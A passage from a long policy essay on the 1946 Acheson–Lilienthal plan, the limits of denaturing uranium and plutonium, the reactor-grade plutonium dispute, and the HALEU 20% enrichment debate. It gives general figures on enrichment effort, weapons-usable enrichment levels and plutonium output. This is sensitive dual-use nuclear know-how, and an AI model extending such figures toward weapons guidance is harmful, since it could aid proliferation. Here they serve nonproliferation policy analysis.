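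Wohlstetter also found the 1946 report inconsistent. The board doubted that anyone would find a way to use denatured material in weapons, and said it would take a very major scientific effort. A few pages later, it predicted that technology would change rapidly and that the line between safe and dangerous activities would move. Both statements can be true, but he was right that they encourage different policies. A government that believed the first would feel free to export reactors, while one that took the second seriously would want to be able to get the fuel back.

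The nuclear industry replied that power reactors were a poor way to get a bomb. An official of Framatome, the French reactor builder, said the worst way to make one was to spend five billion francs on a power reactor. The Atomic Industrial Forum, an American trade association, argued that a government trying to get good weapons material from such a reactor would have to remove the fuel early. This would be expensive, reveal the government's intentions, and put its supply of new fuel at risk.

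Cost is a weak defence, because a country that has already bought a reactor for its electricity gets the plutonium as a by-product. Visibility is a better defence, but Wohlstetter had evidence that reactors also shut down early for ordinary reasons. Commonwealth Edison had emptied Dresden-2 early because fuel rods were leaking. In India, 97% of the fuel discharged from the Tarapur power reactors by September 1975 had leaked. Operators in countries with small grids and poor maintenance also ran their reactors irregularly, so an early shutdown would be weak evidence that a country wanted plutonium for weapons.

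Wohlstetter conceded that earlier forecasts had been wrong to predict that every country able to build a bomb would do so, and he concluded that political will mattered more than technical competence. This is a fair argument against panic, but it does little to defend the rules he was attacking, because a government's will can change in a year and it would still have its lawful plants.

The American energy analyst Amory Lovins and two co-authors went further in *Nuclear Power and Nuclear Bombs* (1980). They argued that every fission technology uses and produces material that is, or can be, concentrated enough to explode. On this view, no activity involving a reactor counts as safe. They thought an effective policy against the spread of weapons was impossible while governments remained committed to nuclear power, but might become possible if that commitment ended.

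The board's best defence is that Wohlstetter was criticising a different system, because the board would never have let nations own enrichment or plutonium plants. His own remedy also drew a line between safe and dangerous, close to the board's. He wanted American exports to go only to countries that acquired no further plants of either sort and no material they could quickly turn into explosives. He was content for them to have low-enriched uranium, since it is not an explosive. The main difference is that he would accept power reactors only if the used fuel went back to the supplier.

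Henry Sokolski, who edited the Wohlstetters' papers with Robert Zarate, draws much the same conclusion in his teaching. His Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) slides keep the distinction between safe and dangerous activities but put nuclear power plants under the heading "On 2nd thought, not so safe". The lecture notes point out that the present rules are far looser than the board's, since they allow nations to enrich uranium, separate plutonium and run any kind of reactor. The evidence from power reactors therefore counts heavily against one of the board's seven classifications, but not against the three-problem test, which would have classed these reactors as dangerous if the board had been less optimistic about plutonium.

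### How well a line can hold for other technologies

The board had some luck that it did not discuss. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe offer a general theory of when governments can agree to limit technologies with both military and civilian uses. Almost every technology has both, so they look at how the two are related.

Their first variable is distinguishability, or how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian use. It depends on whether the two look different, whether engineers develop them differently, whether governments deploy them in different places and patterns, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. When the uses are hard to tell apart, governments need more intrusive inspection to detect cheating.

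The other variable is integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. This determines how much inspectors would learn about matters unrelated to the inspection. Inspecting a uranium plant reveals little about a country's tanks or car industry, but inspecting a technology used throughout the economy could reveal a great deal. Governments therefore have to weigh detecting cheating against disclosing secrets.

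Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 weapons technologies. Some changed character over time, which gave them 29 episodes.

| | Easy to tell military from civilian use | Hard to tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Best prospects: 2 episodes (long-range rockets from 1970, early space technology) | Possible with intrusive inspection: 6 episodes (including nuclear and chemical technology) |
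| **Many uses** | Possible with little or no inspection: 16 episodes (including aircraft and warships) | "Dead zone": 5 episodes (including cyber weapons, recent drones and space technology from 1970) |

Vaynman and Volpe found strong support for the theory in 23 episodes, moderate support in one, and neither support nor contradiction in five. These totals deserve some caution, because Vaynman and Volpe graded both the technologies and how well each episode fit the theory. They also count motor vehicles as strong support because the technology is in the dead zone and no agreement exists, but governments may never have wanted one.

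The technologies that changed category are better evidence. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet space rockets and missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans demanded inspections on the ground, the Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known sites, while the missiles sat in underground silos. The Americans dropped their demand for inspections, and the two governments agreed on limits. Better spy satellites and a more equal balance of forces must have helped, but an American intelligence estimate of 1971 attributed the difference to space rockets and missiles having developed along separate paths.

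In space technology, by contrast, safe and dangerous activities became harder to tell apart. In 1967 governments banned nuclear weapons in orbit without requiring inspections, because American officials were confident that they could recognise an armed satellite. In the 1970s the United States and the Soviet Union turned to space stations and other civilian craft that could manoeuvre and dock in orbit, and a craft that can repair a satellite can also wreck one. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In the first, Soviet negotiators wanted the American space shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that inspections could reveal enough to create "an unacceptable risk". Bad relations cannot fully explain the failures, because the two governments signed a missile treaty in June 1979 while making no progress on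 satellites.

Nuclear technology scores low on both variables. The same plants can produce material for reactors and bombs, and the early stages of a plutonium programme were "scarcely distinguishable" from peaceful work, according to a 1963 American estimate. But the technology has few uses, so governments could accept inspectors. In 1967, West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from West Germany's nuclear plants, but they raised no concerns about the rest of the country's defences.

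The board's plan would have forbidden nations to own any enrichment plant, so inspectors would not have had to distinguish peaceful plants from military ones. The ban would have hurt few other industries, because hardly anyone else needed enriched uranium. The same rule would be ruinous for a technology that thousands of firms depend on.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be such a technology. They predict that military AI systems will look like civilian ones from outside, and that governments will refuse to let rivals examine software used throughout their armies and economies. They conclude that attempts to limit AI capabilities will face insurmountable problems, and suggest agreements on behaviour instead, though governments could then respond only after the damage was done. They assess both AI and nuclear technology as wholes. The board reached a workable proposal by dividing nuclear technology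 into parts and controlling the ones that few people needed. An assessment of AI as a whole does not show whether it has parts like that.

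## Making fissile material harmless before it is handed out

Denaturing meant mixing fissile material with another isotope of the same element. Of the activities the board called safe, only tracer work did not need it. Small research reactors did, although they held too little material for a weapon. Power reactors held more than enough, so their classification as safe depended entirely on denaturing and some supervision.

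In *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the board wrote that denatured material would be "unusable by any methods we now know" for effective explosives until somebody removed the denaturant. Removing it would take complex plants and a large effort by skilled engineers, though the plants would be smaller than the wartime ones. The board also thought reactors could burn denatured fuel with no essential loss of effectiveness.

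The names of the denaturants and the amounts the fuel would need were secret, so the board could not publish them, and readers had to take its claim about denaturing on trust. Time called denaturing the "heart & soul" of the plan and said that only a handful of insiders knew how it worked, though scientists all over the world could guess. The magazine exaggerated denaturing's importance, since international ownership of the dangerous plants mattered more. But a reader could easily conclude that physicists had found a way to make the ingredients of a bomb harmless.

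### What the scientists conceded in April 1946

Groves called together leading scientists who still worked for or advised the Manhattan Project, and the Department of State (1946) released their statement on 9 April. The twelve signers included Hans Bethe, who had run the theoretical physics division at Los Alamos, and Glenn Seaborg, a co-discoverer of plutonium. Another signer, Manson Benedict, headed a division of the company that had designed the Oak Ridge diffusion plant, so he knew better than almost anyone how hard it was to separate isotopes. Oppenheimer and Thomas also signed, less than four weeks after signing the board's report.

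The scientists wrote that the board had never contended, "nor is it in fact true", that denaturing alone could make a system of control safe. This was fair, because the board had always combined denaturing with international ownership. But further on they also conceded that in some cases denaturing "will not completely preclude making atomic weapons", though it would make the weapons much less effective. The board's use of the word "effective" was consistent with this, but few readers would have guessed that denatured material might still explode. The scientists did not say which material they meant, but later disclosures suggest it was plutonium.

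They were also less confident than the board about peaceful uses. Denaturing would affect reactors differently from one material to another, and nobody could estimate its value precisely without more technical information and much more experience with atomic power.

To remove the denaturant, a country would need a smaller plant of the same general type as those at Oak Ridge. The scientists estimated that building one and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take between one and three years. The board had guessed two or three years for the fuel from a single power reactor. The scientists' minimum was half the board's, though the two estimates do not cover exactly the same task.

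A country that already had a separation plant ready to run would need only some months, rather than the one-year minimum, to start producing bombs in significant numbers. Without reasonable assurance that no such plants existed, the scientists thought it "unwise to rely on denaturing" for a delay of as much as a year.

Denaturing therefore could not replace the Authority's monopoly of enrichment, because it would work only while the monopoly held. By 1950, four years later, inspectors probably could not have given the necessary assurance that the Soviet Union had no plants of its own. That year Pike, in *The Acting Chairman of the United States Atomic Energy Commission (Pike)*, told Acheson that Soviet atomic weapons and the great accumulation of fissile material had profoundly altered the assumptions behind international control, though he did not discuss denaturing.

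### Diluted uranium

A useful denaturant must make fissile material unusable in a bomb but leave it usable in a reactor. It must also be an isotope of the same element as the fissile material, or a chemist could remove it. Uranium-238 meets both requirements for uranium-235. A bomb depends on fast neutrons, and uranium-238 absorbs or slows too many of them. Most reactors run on slow neutrons, so they can use fuel that contains only a few per cent uranium-235.

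Ordinary power-reactor fuel contains 3 to 5% uranium-235. Kemp, Lyman and colleagues (2024) note in *The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium* that fuel in this range cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction. Such a reaction becomes possible at around 6%, but at enrichments somewhat above that, a weapon would still need a prohibitive amount of material. The board's claim therefore holds up well for fresh, ordinary fuel.

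Diluting uranium is easy. If p is the share of uranium-235 in the enriched material, d the share wanted after dilution and n the share in natural uranium, each kilogram of enriched material needs this many kilograms of natural uranium:

M = (p − d) / (d − n)

Diluting one kilogram of uranium enriched to 90% takes about 3.7 kg of natural uranium to reach 19.75%, or about 20 kg to reach 5%. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons stockpile and works to prevent the spread of weapons, now dilutes surplus weapons uranium into reactor fuel for industry, according to NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* (2026).

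Reversing the dilution takes an enrichment plant, but the diluted uranium needs less enrichment work than natural uranium would. The next table uses the standard measure of enrichment effort and assumes tails of 0.3%, as in the earlier example of ten tonnes of natural uranium.

| Uranium-235 in the fuel | Share of the work from natural uranium to 90% already done |
|---|---|
| 5% | About 71% |
| 10% | About 83% |
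| 19.75% | About 90% |

Someone who starts with fuel at 19.75% has only a tenth of the enrichment work left. This explains why the scientists of 1946 could think a plant much smaller than Oak Ridge would be enough. The protection from denaturing depends on the percentage chosen, because fuel at 5% leaves almost three times as much work as fuel at 19.75%.

Used fuel remains a problem whatever the percentage, because it contains plutonium made from the denaturant itself. That plutonium is dangerous unless it can be denatured too.

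### Why plutonium is different

The obvious candidate for denaturing plutonium is plutonium-240. It forms in a reactor when plutonium-239 captures a neutron without splitting, so its share grows the longer the fuel stays in. Weapon-makers want plutonium-239 as pure as possible, so they take the fuel out early. Power companies leave it in longer to get more energy from it, which also produces more of the supposed denaturant without any extra step.

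American officials sort plutonium into grades by its share of plutonium-240:

| Grade | Plutonium-240 |
|---|---|
| Weapon-grade | Less than 7% |
| Fuel-grade | 7% to just under 19% |
| Reactor-grade | 19% or more |

Unlike adding uranium-238 to uranium-235, adding plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 does not stop an explosive chain reaction, because fast neutrons can split plutonium-240. However, some plutonium-240 nuclei split on their own and release neutrons that can start the chain reaction too early. The explosion is then likely to be smaller and harder to predict. Reactor-grade plutonium is also hotter and more radioactive than weapons-grade plutonium, which makes it unpleasant to handle.

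These drawbacks for a weapon-maker do not make the material harmless. The National Academy of Sciences' *Management and Disposition of Excess Weapons Plutonium* (1994) found that "virtually any combination of plutonium isotopes" can be used to make a nuclear weapon, though some are less convenient and less efficient than others. The academy considered the theft of separated plutonium a grave security risk whatever its grade. Diluting plutonium also would not delay a thief or a government by the one to three years needed to build a separation plant, because they would not need to remove the plutonium-240.

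### The 1962 test and the people who doubt it

In July 1977 the American government declassified the fact that it had exploded a device made with reactor-grade plutonium. The Department of Energy's *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium* gives a few more details, released in 1994. The test took place underground in Nevada in 1962, had a yield of less than 20 kilotons and used plutonium from Britain. It was meant to find out whether such material could be used as an explosive. The department called the test successful and said that this result, together with its other test data and its ability to predict results, showed that weapons could be made from reactor-grade plutonium. It withheld the plutonium's isotopic composition because the information might help other countries.

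Several specialists publicly reached the same conclusion. In 1976 the American weapon designer Robert Selden called the idea of denatured plutonium "fallacious". Amory Lovins explained the physics in *Nuclear Weapons and Power-Reactor Plutonium* (*Nature*, 1980). He accepted that a high share of plutonium-240 could make a bomb's expected yield lower and much less predictable, perhaps to the point where it would devastate only a modest part of a city. But he argued that a moderately capable designer could do better. He also thought the added technical difficulty might matter less than how easily a country could get power-reactor plutonium, politically and economically.

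J. Carson Mark had headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos for a quarter of a century. In *Explosive properties of reactor-grade plutonium*, Mark (1993) gathered long-public information for policymakers. He concluded that reactor-grade plutonium would not stop terrorist groups, or states close to having a weapon, from building one. The National Academy of Sciences cited his article when it reached its own finding a year later.

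The critics concentrate on the 1962 test. Until the 1970s American officials had no separate category for fuel-grade plutonium and called everything above 7% plutonium-240 reactor-grade. The department has never said which definition it used when it described the test. Jones (2013), in *What Was the Pu-240 Content of the Plutonium*, collects the objections in order to refute them. Alexander DeVolpi, a physicist formerly at Argonne National Laboratory, wrote in 1996 of "government deception" and argued that the plutonium was fuel-grade or near the boundary. John Carlson and colleagues at the Australian safeguards office also called it fuel-grade, and in 2006 the office put the share of plutonium-240 at 14 to 18%. Bruno Pellaud, a former deputy head of the IAEA, put it at 12%, citing an unnamed source.

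Jones replies by working out what plutonium American and British reactors could have supplied. In October 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission asked Hanford for 11 kg of plutonium with 20% plutonium-240. Hanford had never left fuel in its reactors anywhere near long enough to make this, and the fuel elements kept rupturing. It gave up after nearly two years, having made about 10 kg at 15%. Meanwhile, British engineers were leaving some fuel in their military reactors for unusually long periods to test it for a new generation of power stations. By mid-1962 they could have supplied kilograms of plutonium at 20 to 23%.

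Mark said in 1993 that the test had used plutonium with the highest share of plutonium-240 available. Jones reasons that the Americans already had plutonium with a 15% share, so they would hardly have asked the British for any with less. He concludes that the test very probably used plutonium containing 20 to 23% plutonium-240, which is also reactor-grade by today's definition.

This evidence against the figure of 12% is persuasive but circumstantial, and it depends heavily on Mark's recollection. The government has not said which 1962 test this was, and the 36 that fit the description run from January to December. If the test was early in the year, the British mid-year figures are less useful. Jones also concedes that today's power reactors discharge plutonium with the equivalent of more than 30% plutonium-240, a grade nobody is known to have tested.

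The dispute over the percentage matters less than either side tends to suggest, because the American claim never depended on one explosion and the National Academy's finding covers virtually every mixture of plutonium isotopes. The doubters have a better argument about what a government would choose. As far as anyone knows, no country has built its arsenal from reactor-grade plutonium. The Department of Energy explained that the United States had not done so because it would have had to pay for remote-controlled factories and worry about radiation exposure among its troops. A government with time and money would probably make better material. But the board's test for a safe activity was that it could not physically contribute to a weapon, and reactor-grade plutonium fails that test even if governments would rather not use it.

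The question has practical consequences again. Kovac (2026), in *Trump plan to give start-ups plutonium harvested from Cold War–era nuclear weapons*, reports that experts consider the plan risky and that the United States has no reactors of the type that can use such fuel. Mixing the plutonium with uranium would dilute it, but a chemist can separate the two elements, so this is not denaturing as the scientists of 1946 used the word.

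### The search for fuel that resists misuse

After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, engineers looked again for a fuel cycle that would keep weapons material out of national hands. Thorium looked promising because it contains no uranium-238 and so makes almost no plutonium. It makes uranium-233 instead, which is also good weapons material but, unlike plutonium, can be denatured with uranium-238.

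Because less uranium-233 is needed for a weapon, the limit has to be lower. American specialists treat 12% uranium-233 as equivalent to 20% uranium-235. For uranium that contains both isotopes, they use a weighted sum:

(share of uranium-233) + 0.6 × (share of uranium-235) < 12%

One rule treats uranium as denatured if its percentage of uranium-233 plus 0.6 times its percentage of uranium-235 is below 12%. Uranium with 8% uranium-233 and 5% uranium-235 comes to 11%, so it would count as denatured. With 10% uranium-233 and 5% uranium-235, it would come to 13% and fail.

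Harold Feiveson and Theodore Taylor of Princeton University promoted this cycle in 1976. They wanted national power stations to run on denatured uranium-233 and thorium, while international centres did the reprocessing and burned the plutonium. This was close to the division the Acheson–Lilienthal board had proposed thirty years earlier, and it also depended on international operation of the dangerous activities. Most of the uranium-233 would have to come from reactors inside the centres, since hardly any exists in nature.

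The uranium-238 added as a denaturant also produces some plutonium, though less than an ordinary reactor makes, because thorium replaces much of the uranium-238. The recovered uranium-233 contains a trace of uranium-232, whose decay products emit radiation so penetrating that workers have to make new fuel by remote control. The radiation discourages theft, but remote work raises the cost of the fuel. An American reactor at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, ran on thorium and uranium-233 from 1977 to 1982 and produced slightly more fissile material than it used. Its uranium-233 was not denatured, however, and no country has adopted the denatured cycle for commercial power.

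In April 1977 President Carter put off commercial reprocessing in the United States indefinitely and proposed an international study of the alternatives. That study, the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, opened in Washington in October and finished in Vienna in February 1980. Experts from several dozen countries worked in eight groups, which covered subjects including uranium supplies, enrichment, fast reactors, thorium and waste.

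The participants did not find a technical solution. They concluded that no fuel cycle was clearly safest in all circumstances and that technical measures could do a good deal against theft but much less against governments. A thief may be unable to handle intensely radioactive fuel or enrich diluted uranium, but a state can build the necessary plants. The participants put more weight on international inspection and on arrangements for fuel supply and storage.

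Politics influenced this result. France, Britain, West Germany and Japan had invested in reprocessing and resented Carter's policy, so a report that needed everyone's agreement was unlikely to recommend that they stop. But the distinction between thieves and governments does not depend on that bargaining. The scientists' 1946 statement had already implied it, since denaturing gave little protection against a country that owned a separation plant.

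Some engineers have kept looking for a better way to denature plutonium. The main candidate is plutonium-238, which gives off several hundred times as much heat as the same weight of plutonium-239. Groups in Japan, Germany and elsewhere proposed adding neptunium or americium to reactor fuel so that the plutonium it produced would contain several per cent plutonium-238. They argued that this would make the plutonium too hot for all but the most advanced weapon-makers to use. However, the heat fades because plutonium-238 has a half-life of about 88 years. A stock that started with 8% plutonium-238 would have about 4% after 88 years, while nearly all the plutonium-239 would remain.

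The IAEA makes almost no allowance for this kind of denaturing. It exempts plutonium from inspection only if at least 80% of it is plutonium-238, a material made for spacecraft batteries. For all other plutonium, it sets the same significant quantity of 8 kg, whether the material came from a weapons reactor or a power station.

Specialists now use the term "proliferation resistance" for features of a nuclear system that make it harder for a state to divert material or misuse the technology. The Generation IV International Forum, through which governments cooperate on new reactor types, has a method for assessing it. Analysts first specify a state's aims and technical abilities and list the routes it might take to a weapon. For each route they then estimate the technical difficulty, cost and time, the type of material the state would end up with, the chance that inspectors would notice, and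 how much inspection that would take. The method compares routes but does not certify a system as proliferation-proof. The same reactor might be a poor route to a weapon for a country with no other nuclear plants and a convenient one for a country that does its own reprocessing. This aim is more modest than the board's, and more realistic. NNSA now helps American companies work on proliferation resistance while they are still designing their plants, when changes are cheaper.

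### How 20% became the line

Diluting uranium is the only one of these attempts to denature nuclear material that governments still rely on. They treat uranium with less than 20% uranium-235 as unsuitable for weapons unless somebody enriches it further. The 20% limit dates from 1954, when the United States was preparing to export research reactors and wanted to know how highly it could safely enrich their fuel.

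Drawing on information from Los Alamos, Lawrence Hafstad, who directed reactor development at the Atomic Energy Commission, reported that uranium enriched to 10% was "not suitable for any practical weapon". Between 10 and 20%, he considered it safe only if no country received more than a certain amount, which fell by more than two-thirds as the enrichment rose from 10 to 20%. Above 20%, he recommended no exports. *NNSA to ask for risk assessment of weapons usability*, published by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, quotes his report.

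Hafstad's rule limited both quality and quantity, much as the board's criterion for safe installations had. Later officials kept the 20% threshold but dropped the limit on quantity. In the 1960s the commission exempted any amount of uranium enriched below 20% from its domestic security rules, and in 1979 its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), adopted the same threshold. Kemp and colleagues cannot say for certain why, because the details are still classified. They suggest that the exemption seemed harmless when only research reactors used such fuel, in small amounts. The commission's industry advisers also expected most future reactors to run on plutonium, which would have been a much greater worry.

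The United States did not always keep to even the 20% limit. According to IPFM, the United States and the Soviet Union competed for allies during the Cold War by exporting research reactors with fuel enriched to more than 90% to about forty countries without nuclear weapons. The United States returned to the limit for new exports after India's 1974 nuclear test. The participants in the fuel cycle evaluation also endorsed the limit, describing it as an adequate barrier for research-reactor fuel. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States and Russia stepped up work to convert the reactors they had supplied to fuel enriched to 19.75%.

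This was an improvement, since it replaced material that could go straight into a weapon. But it also encouraged people to think of 20% enrichment as a physical threshold. Mark had told Congress in 1984 that uranium enriched to as little as 10% was usable in weapons.

### The argument over HALEU

High-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) is enriched to between 10% and just under 20%, although many American officials start the range at 5%. It lets designers build smaller reactors that run longer between refuellings. More than half of the small modular reactors in development will need it, according to the World Nuclear Association's *High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium (HALEU)*.

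Kemp and colleagues challenged the 20% line in *Science* in June 2024. They used unclassified data and a formula from the Manhattan Project to estimate that uranium above about 12% could be used in a practical weapon without further enrichment. They were more concerned about quantity. Governments had tolerated HALEU because a research reactor holds little of it, but the new power reactors would hold several hundred to many thousands of kilograms. The IAEA counts 380 kg at 19.75% as one significant quantity, so a core with 5,000 kg would contain about thirteen.

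They wanted Congress to order a new study by the weapons laboratories, with an independent review and an unclassified summary. On the evidence they had, they favoured limiting power-reactor fuel to enrichments below 10 to 12%. If companies kept using higher enrichments, they thought large amounts should have the same protection as weapons uranium. The present rules require guards to prevent a theft of weapons uranium, but only to detect a theft of HALEU early.

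The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body with more than 10,000 members, replied in September. It said research reactors worldwide had used HALEU for more than sixty years with no evidence of attempted diversion. It accused Kemp and colleagues of ignoring IAEA inspections and export controls, and of underestimating the engineering needed to turn reactor fuel into a weapon, a conversion it thought impossible for some types of fuel. It also objected that the United States should not redefine weapons-usable uranium on its own, and that a review would not be objective when the critics had already suggested its outcome.

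The society was right to object to the claim that countries with HALEU would be "only days away from a bomb". Kemp and colleagues gave no timetable to support it, and the time needed would depend considerably on the form of the fuel. Its point about unilateral action is also reasonable, because a lower American limit would achieve little if Russia and China, the only countries that can produce HALEU on a large scale, kept exporting it at 19.75%.

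But the safety record of research reactors is weak evidence about power reactors, because it comes from a period when each site held small amounts, and that would change. The society also offered no calculation of its own against the 12% estimate. It questioned the usefulness of the formula and deferred to NNSA on the physics. Its own magazine had treated the question as open a few months earlier, when Prasad (2024), in *How robust is HALEU from a nonproliferation perspective?*, discussed a National Academies report that had raised the possibility of faster proliferation. The people who could settle the technical point work with classified data that outsiders on both sides don't have.

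NNSA seemed ready to settle whether HALEU can be used in weapons. On 2 January 2025 its administrator, Jill Hruby, wrote in reply to the *Science* article that the agency was finalising plans to commission a study from the National Academies. The NNSA (2025) statement adds that the agency had regularly evaluated the risks of HALEU, but that the reports were largely classified. Hruby left office that month with the change of administration. IPFM still expected the study to go ahead, but no committee or public report appears to have followed by December 2026. The National Academies did announce a webinar on proliferation resistance, *Artificial Intelligence, Proliferation Resistance, and Security by Design*, but that is a different subject.

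In January 2026 the Department of Energy awarded $900 million each to General Matter and American Centrifuge Operating to produce HALEU in the United States, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., China Expand Uranium Enrichment* (2026). GAO's *Nuclear Fuel* (2026), an audit for Congress, found that estimates of demand varied and that the department had not documented any analysis of whether its awards would be enough to get production going. In July the department promised HALEU to NASA for a nuclear-powered mission to Mars and to Radiant Industries for a small Air Force reactor, according to World Nuclear News' *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations* (2026).

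Regulators have moved a little towards the critics on theft. In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission proposed new security rules, mainly to reduce the industry's costs. Its *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) estimates net savings of $561 million to $1.01 billion over thirty years. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) attacks most of the package but welcomes a provision that would require owners of HALEU to protect it more strongly. Edwin Lyman, one of the five critics in *Science*, directs the group's work on nuclear power safety, and the group saw the provision as recognition that HALEU is more dangerous than regulators had assumed.

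Comments on the proposal closed on 27 July. At the end of October the NRC completed its first major change to reactor regulations under the same presidential order, but this was a different rule, about the use of government test data in licence applications (gHale, 2026, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*). Better guards would in any case protect HALEU only from thieves. They would not stop a government from using its own fuel in a weapon. The board had that case in mind in 1946, and it was the one that most worried Kemp and colleagues.

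General Matter applied in September 2026 for a licence to build an enrichment plant at Paducah, Kentucky, and plans to ask in 2027 for permission to make HALEU there. The company has already begun preparing the site for it. The limit for low-enriched uranium is still 20%, and most designers of the new reactors prefer fuel enriched to 19.75%.

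## Giving an authority the dangerous work and licensing the rest

Under the board's plan, governments and companies would handle fissile material only in denatured form, and they would lease it from the Authority rather than own it. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* said that to do this, the Authority would need the power to own property, mine, manufacture, do research, sell, license and inspect. These powers would make it part industrial company and part regulator. The board would accept either a commission or a corporation, provided that it belonged to the United Nations and had its own charter.

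### From the deposit to a national reactor

A batch of uranium would go through five stages, and the Authority would control it at every stage after the survey.

| Stage | Who owns the uranium | Who does the work | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | The existing owner, until the Authority buys or leases the deposit | The Authority's geologists | The Authority, which may return to any region |
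| Mine and refinery | The Authority | The Authority's staff | The Authority's auditors |
| Enrichment plant or production reactor | The Authority | The Authority's staff | The Authority's auditors |
| Stockpile | The Authority | The Authority's staff, perhaps with a small United Nations guard | The Authority's auditors |
| National reactor | The Authority, which leases out the fuel | National or private operators | The Authority's visiting engineers |

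The board expected the Authority to plan production and control together. For example, the Authority might choose one method of separating uranium isotopes over another because auditors could follow it more easily, or avoid a site where local politics would make control difficult.

The board never published how far the Authority would dilute its fuel. If the plant enriched this batch to 5%, a common level today, it would produce about 850 kg of fuel containing 43 kg of uranium-235, assuming tails of 0.3%. The Authority would keep the other nine tonnes or so as tails. Splitting a gram of uranium-235 releases about one megawatt-day of heat, so the fuel could run a reactor with a heat output of 100 MW for roughly fourteen months. The operators would then need more fuel, and the Authority could refuse to supply it if they had broken their licensing terms.

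The Authority would mostly be checking itself until it leased the fuel out. The board saw this as a strength, because the people who designed the plants would also be responsible for making diversion easy to detect. It did not propose separate auditors to count the Authority's uranium. National inspectors might have been a useful check on an organisation that owned all the world's bomb material, but they would also have learned a lot about how to make that material.

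### What a licence would require

The board expected the Authority to deal with governments, which would pass licences and fuel on to their own universities and companies. Anyone who wanted to build a research reactor would submit the design, and the Authority's engineers would approve it or suggest improvements. The licence would set a maximum power level. Reactors for making radioactive isotopes would need the same kind of licence. The Authority could also make isotopes in its own production plants and leave the chemical purification to national firms, since that work posed no threat.

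*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* argued that a country could have a dozen or more research reactors without any real danger. That claim depends heavily on the power limit. At one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day, twelve natural-uranium reactors of 1 MW each would together make 8 kg in about 22 months. For that to take twenty years, the Authority would have to limit each reactor to about 0.09 MW. The limit could be somewhat higher with denatured fuel, but the Authority would have to set it for a country's reactors as a group.

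Power reactors needed closer control because their operators might replace inert parts with uranium or thorium. The board therefore wanted designs that left no place to insert either metal and made any structural iron or lead impossible to remove. The Authority would review each design and perhaps inspect the construction to check that the builders had followed the plans.

Leasing the fuel instead of selling it would give the Authority two advantages. The Authority could write a right of access into the lease, so its staff would enter reactor buildings under a contract that the government had signed to get fuel. It would also still own the fuel. A government that bought fuel could claim the right to store it, but one that kept leased fuel against the Authority's wishes would be in breach of the lease, whatever its purpose.

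The board's account of leasing does not cover what would happen to used fuel. As the owner, the Authority could presumably have demanded it back, which would have mattered a great deal for fuel containing plutonium.

### Engineers who were also inspectors

The board wanted scientists and engineers, rather than full-time inspectors, to visit licensed reactors. The Authority's scientists would occasionally visit research reactors, partly to do research. Engineers would visit power reactors often, and their main purpose "might well be to furnish engineering services and advice to the operators". The board thought these visitors would find out more this way than by openly inspecting.

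The board hoped this arrangement would avoid the poor recruits and outdated knowledge it expected of a pure inspectorate. Operators would also have a reason to show the engineers round and describe their difficulties. Enrichment plants used enormous amounts of electricity, so Authority staff who understood a region's power needs from their work in the power business might notice unexplained demand.

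Leases gave the Authority access only to places that held leased material. The board suggested that if the Authority suspected a secret plant elsewhere, it could take its evidence to a body such as the International Court, which could then ask the government to let the Authority's staff in. The board admitted that this idea raised many questions. One is what would happen if the government refused, since the court would only be making a request.

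In *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, Wu (1972) reports that Conant and Groves, two members of Acheson's committee, thought the board had played down inspection too much. Conant considered freedom of access vital. Lilienthal agreed to changes, but Wu finds that the report's tone on inspection stayed negative. The United Nations Atomic Energy Commission began debating the American proposals in June 1946 and later drafted 21 detailed proposals on inspections and surveys, including procedures for obtaining warrants.

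The board did not discuss the conflict of interest in its own arrangement. An engineer who has spent years helping a plant run well may be slow to report its managers, and an agency that approved a design may be slow to admit that the design was unsafe. The same conflict later arose in the United States, where Congress broke up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 partly because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

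### Spreading the plants among nations

In 1946 every large plant for making fissile material was in the United States. The board wrote in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* that other countries could find security only by trusting American intentions or starting secret programmes of their own. It wanted the Authority to build similar plants in other countries and divide its stockpiles among them. The charter would probably have to include this plan, since the purpose was to maintain a strategic balance even if the Authority or the United Nations collapsed.

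This arrangement would put the means of making bomb material inside every major power, including any that later turned aggressive. The board accepted that the Authority could not defend a plant against the country around it. United Nations guards might be desirable, but they would be "little more than a token". The board relied instead on other countries having similar plants on their own soil, so that a seizure need not leave them behind. The Authority would also keep its stocks small, and denatured or at low concentration where possible, so that a country that seized a plant would still need a year or more to make a militarily important number of bombs.

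This reply is strongest for a few large powers with comparable plants, and even for them it is rather grim. If one government seized the plants in its territory, the others' remedy would be to seize the plants in theirs, which would end the Authority and start an arms race from roughly equal positions. A small country with no plant would have to rely on an ally. Even with equal plants, a country with long-range bombers or a secret weapons workshop could do more with the same amount of plutonium.

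The reply also depends on governments acting. In April 1946, John Hancock, a member of Baruch's delegation, noted in *Memorandum of Conversation* that Oppenheimer had great faith that Americans would respond quickly to a violation. Hancock was doubtful. He wrote that everyone had known Germany and Japan were rearming before the war, yet the other powers had not prepared.

Still, the board expected that without an agreement other countries would build their own plants anyway, and a government with its own plant has no need to seize one. To take over an Authority plant, a government would have to expel the international staff, which it could hardly do in secret.

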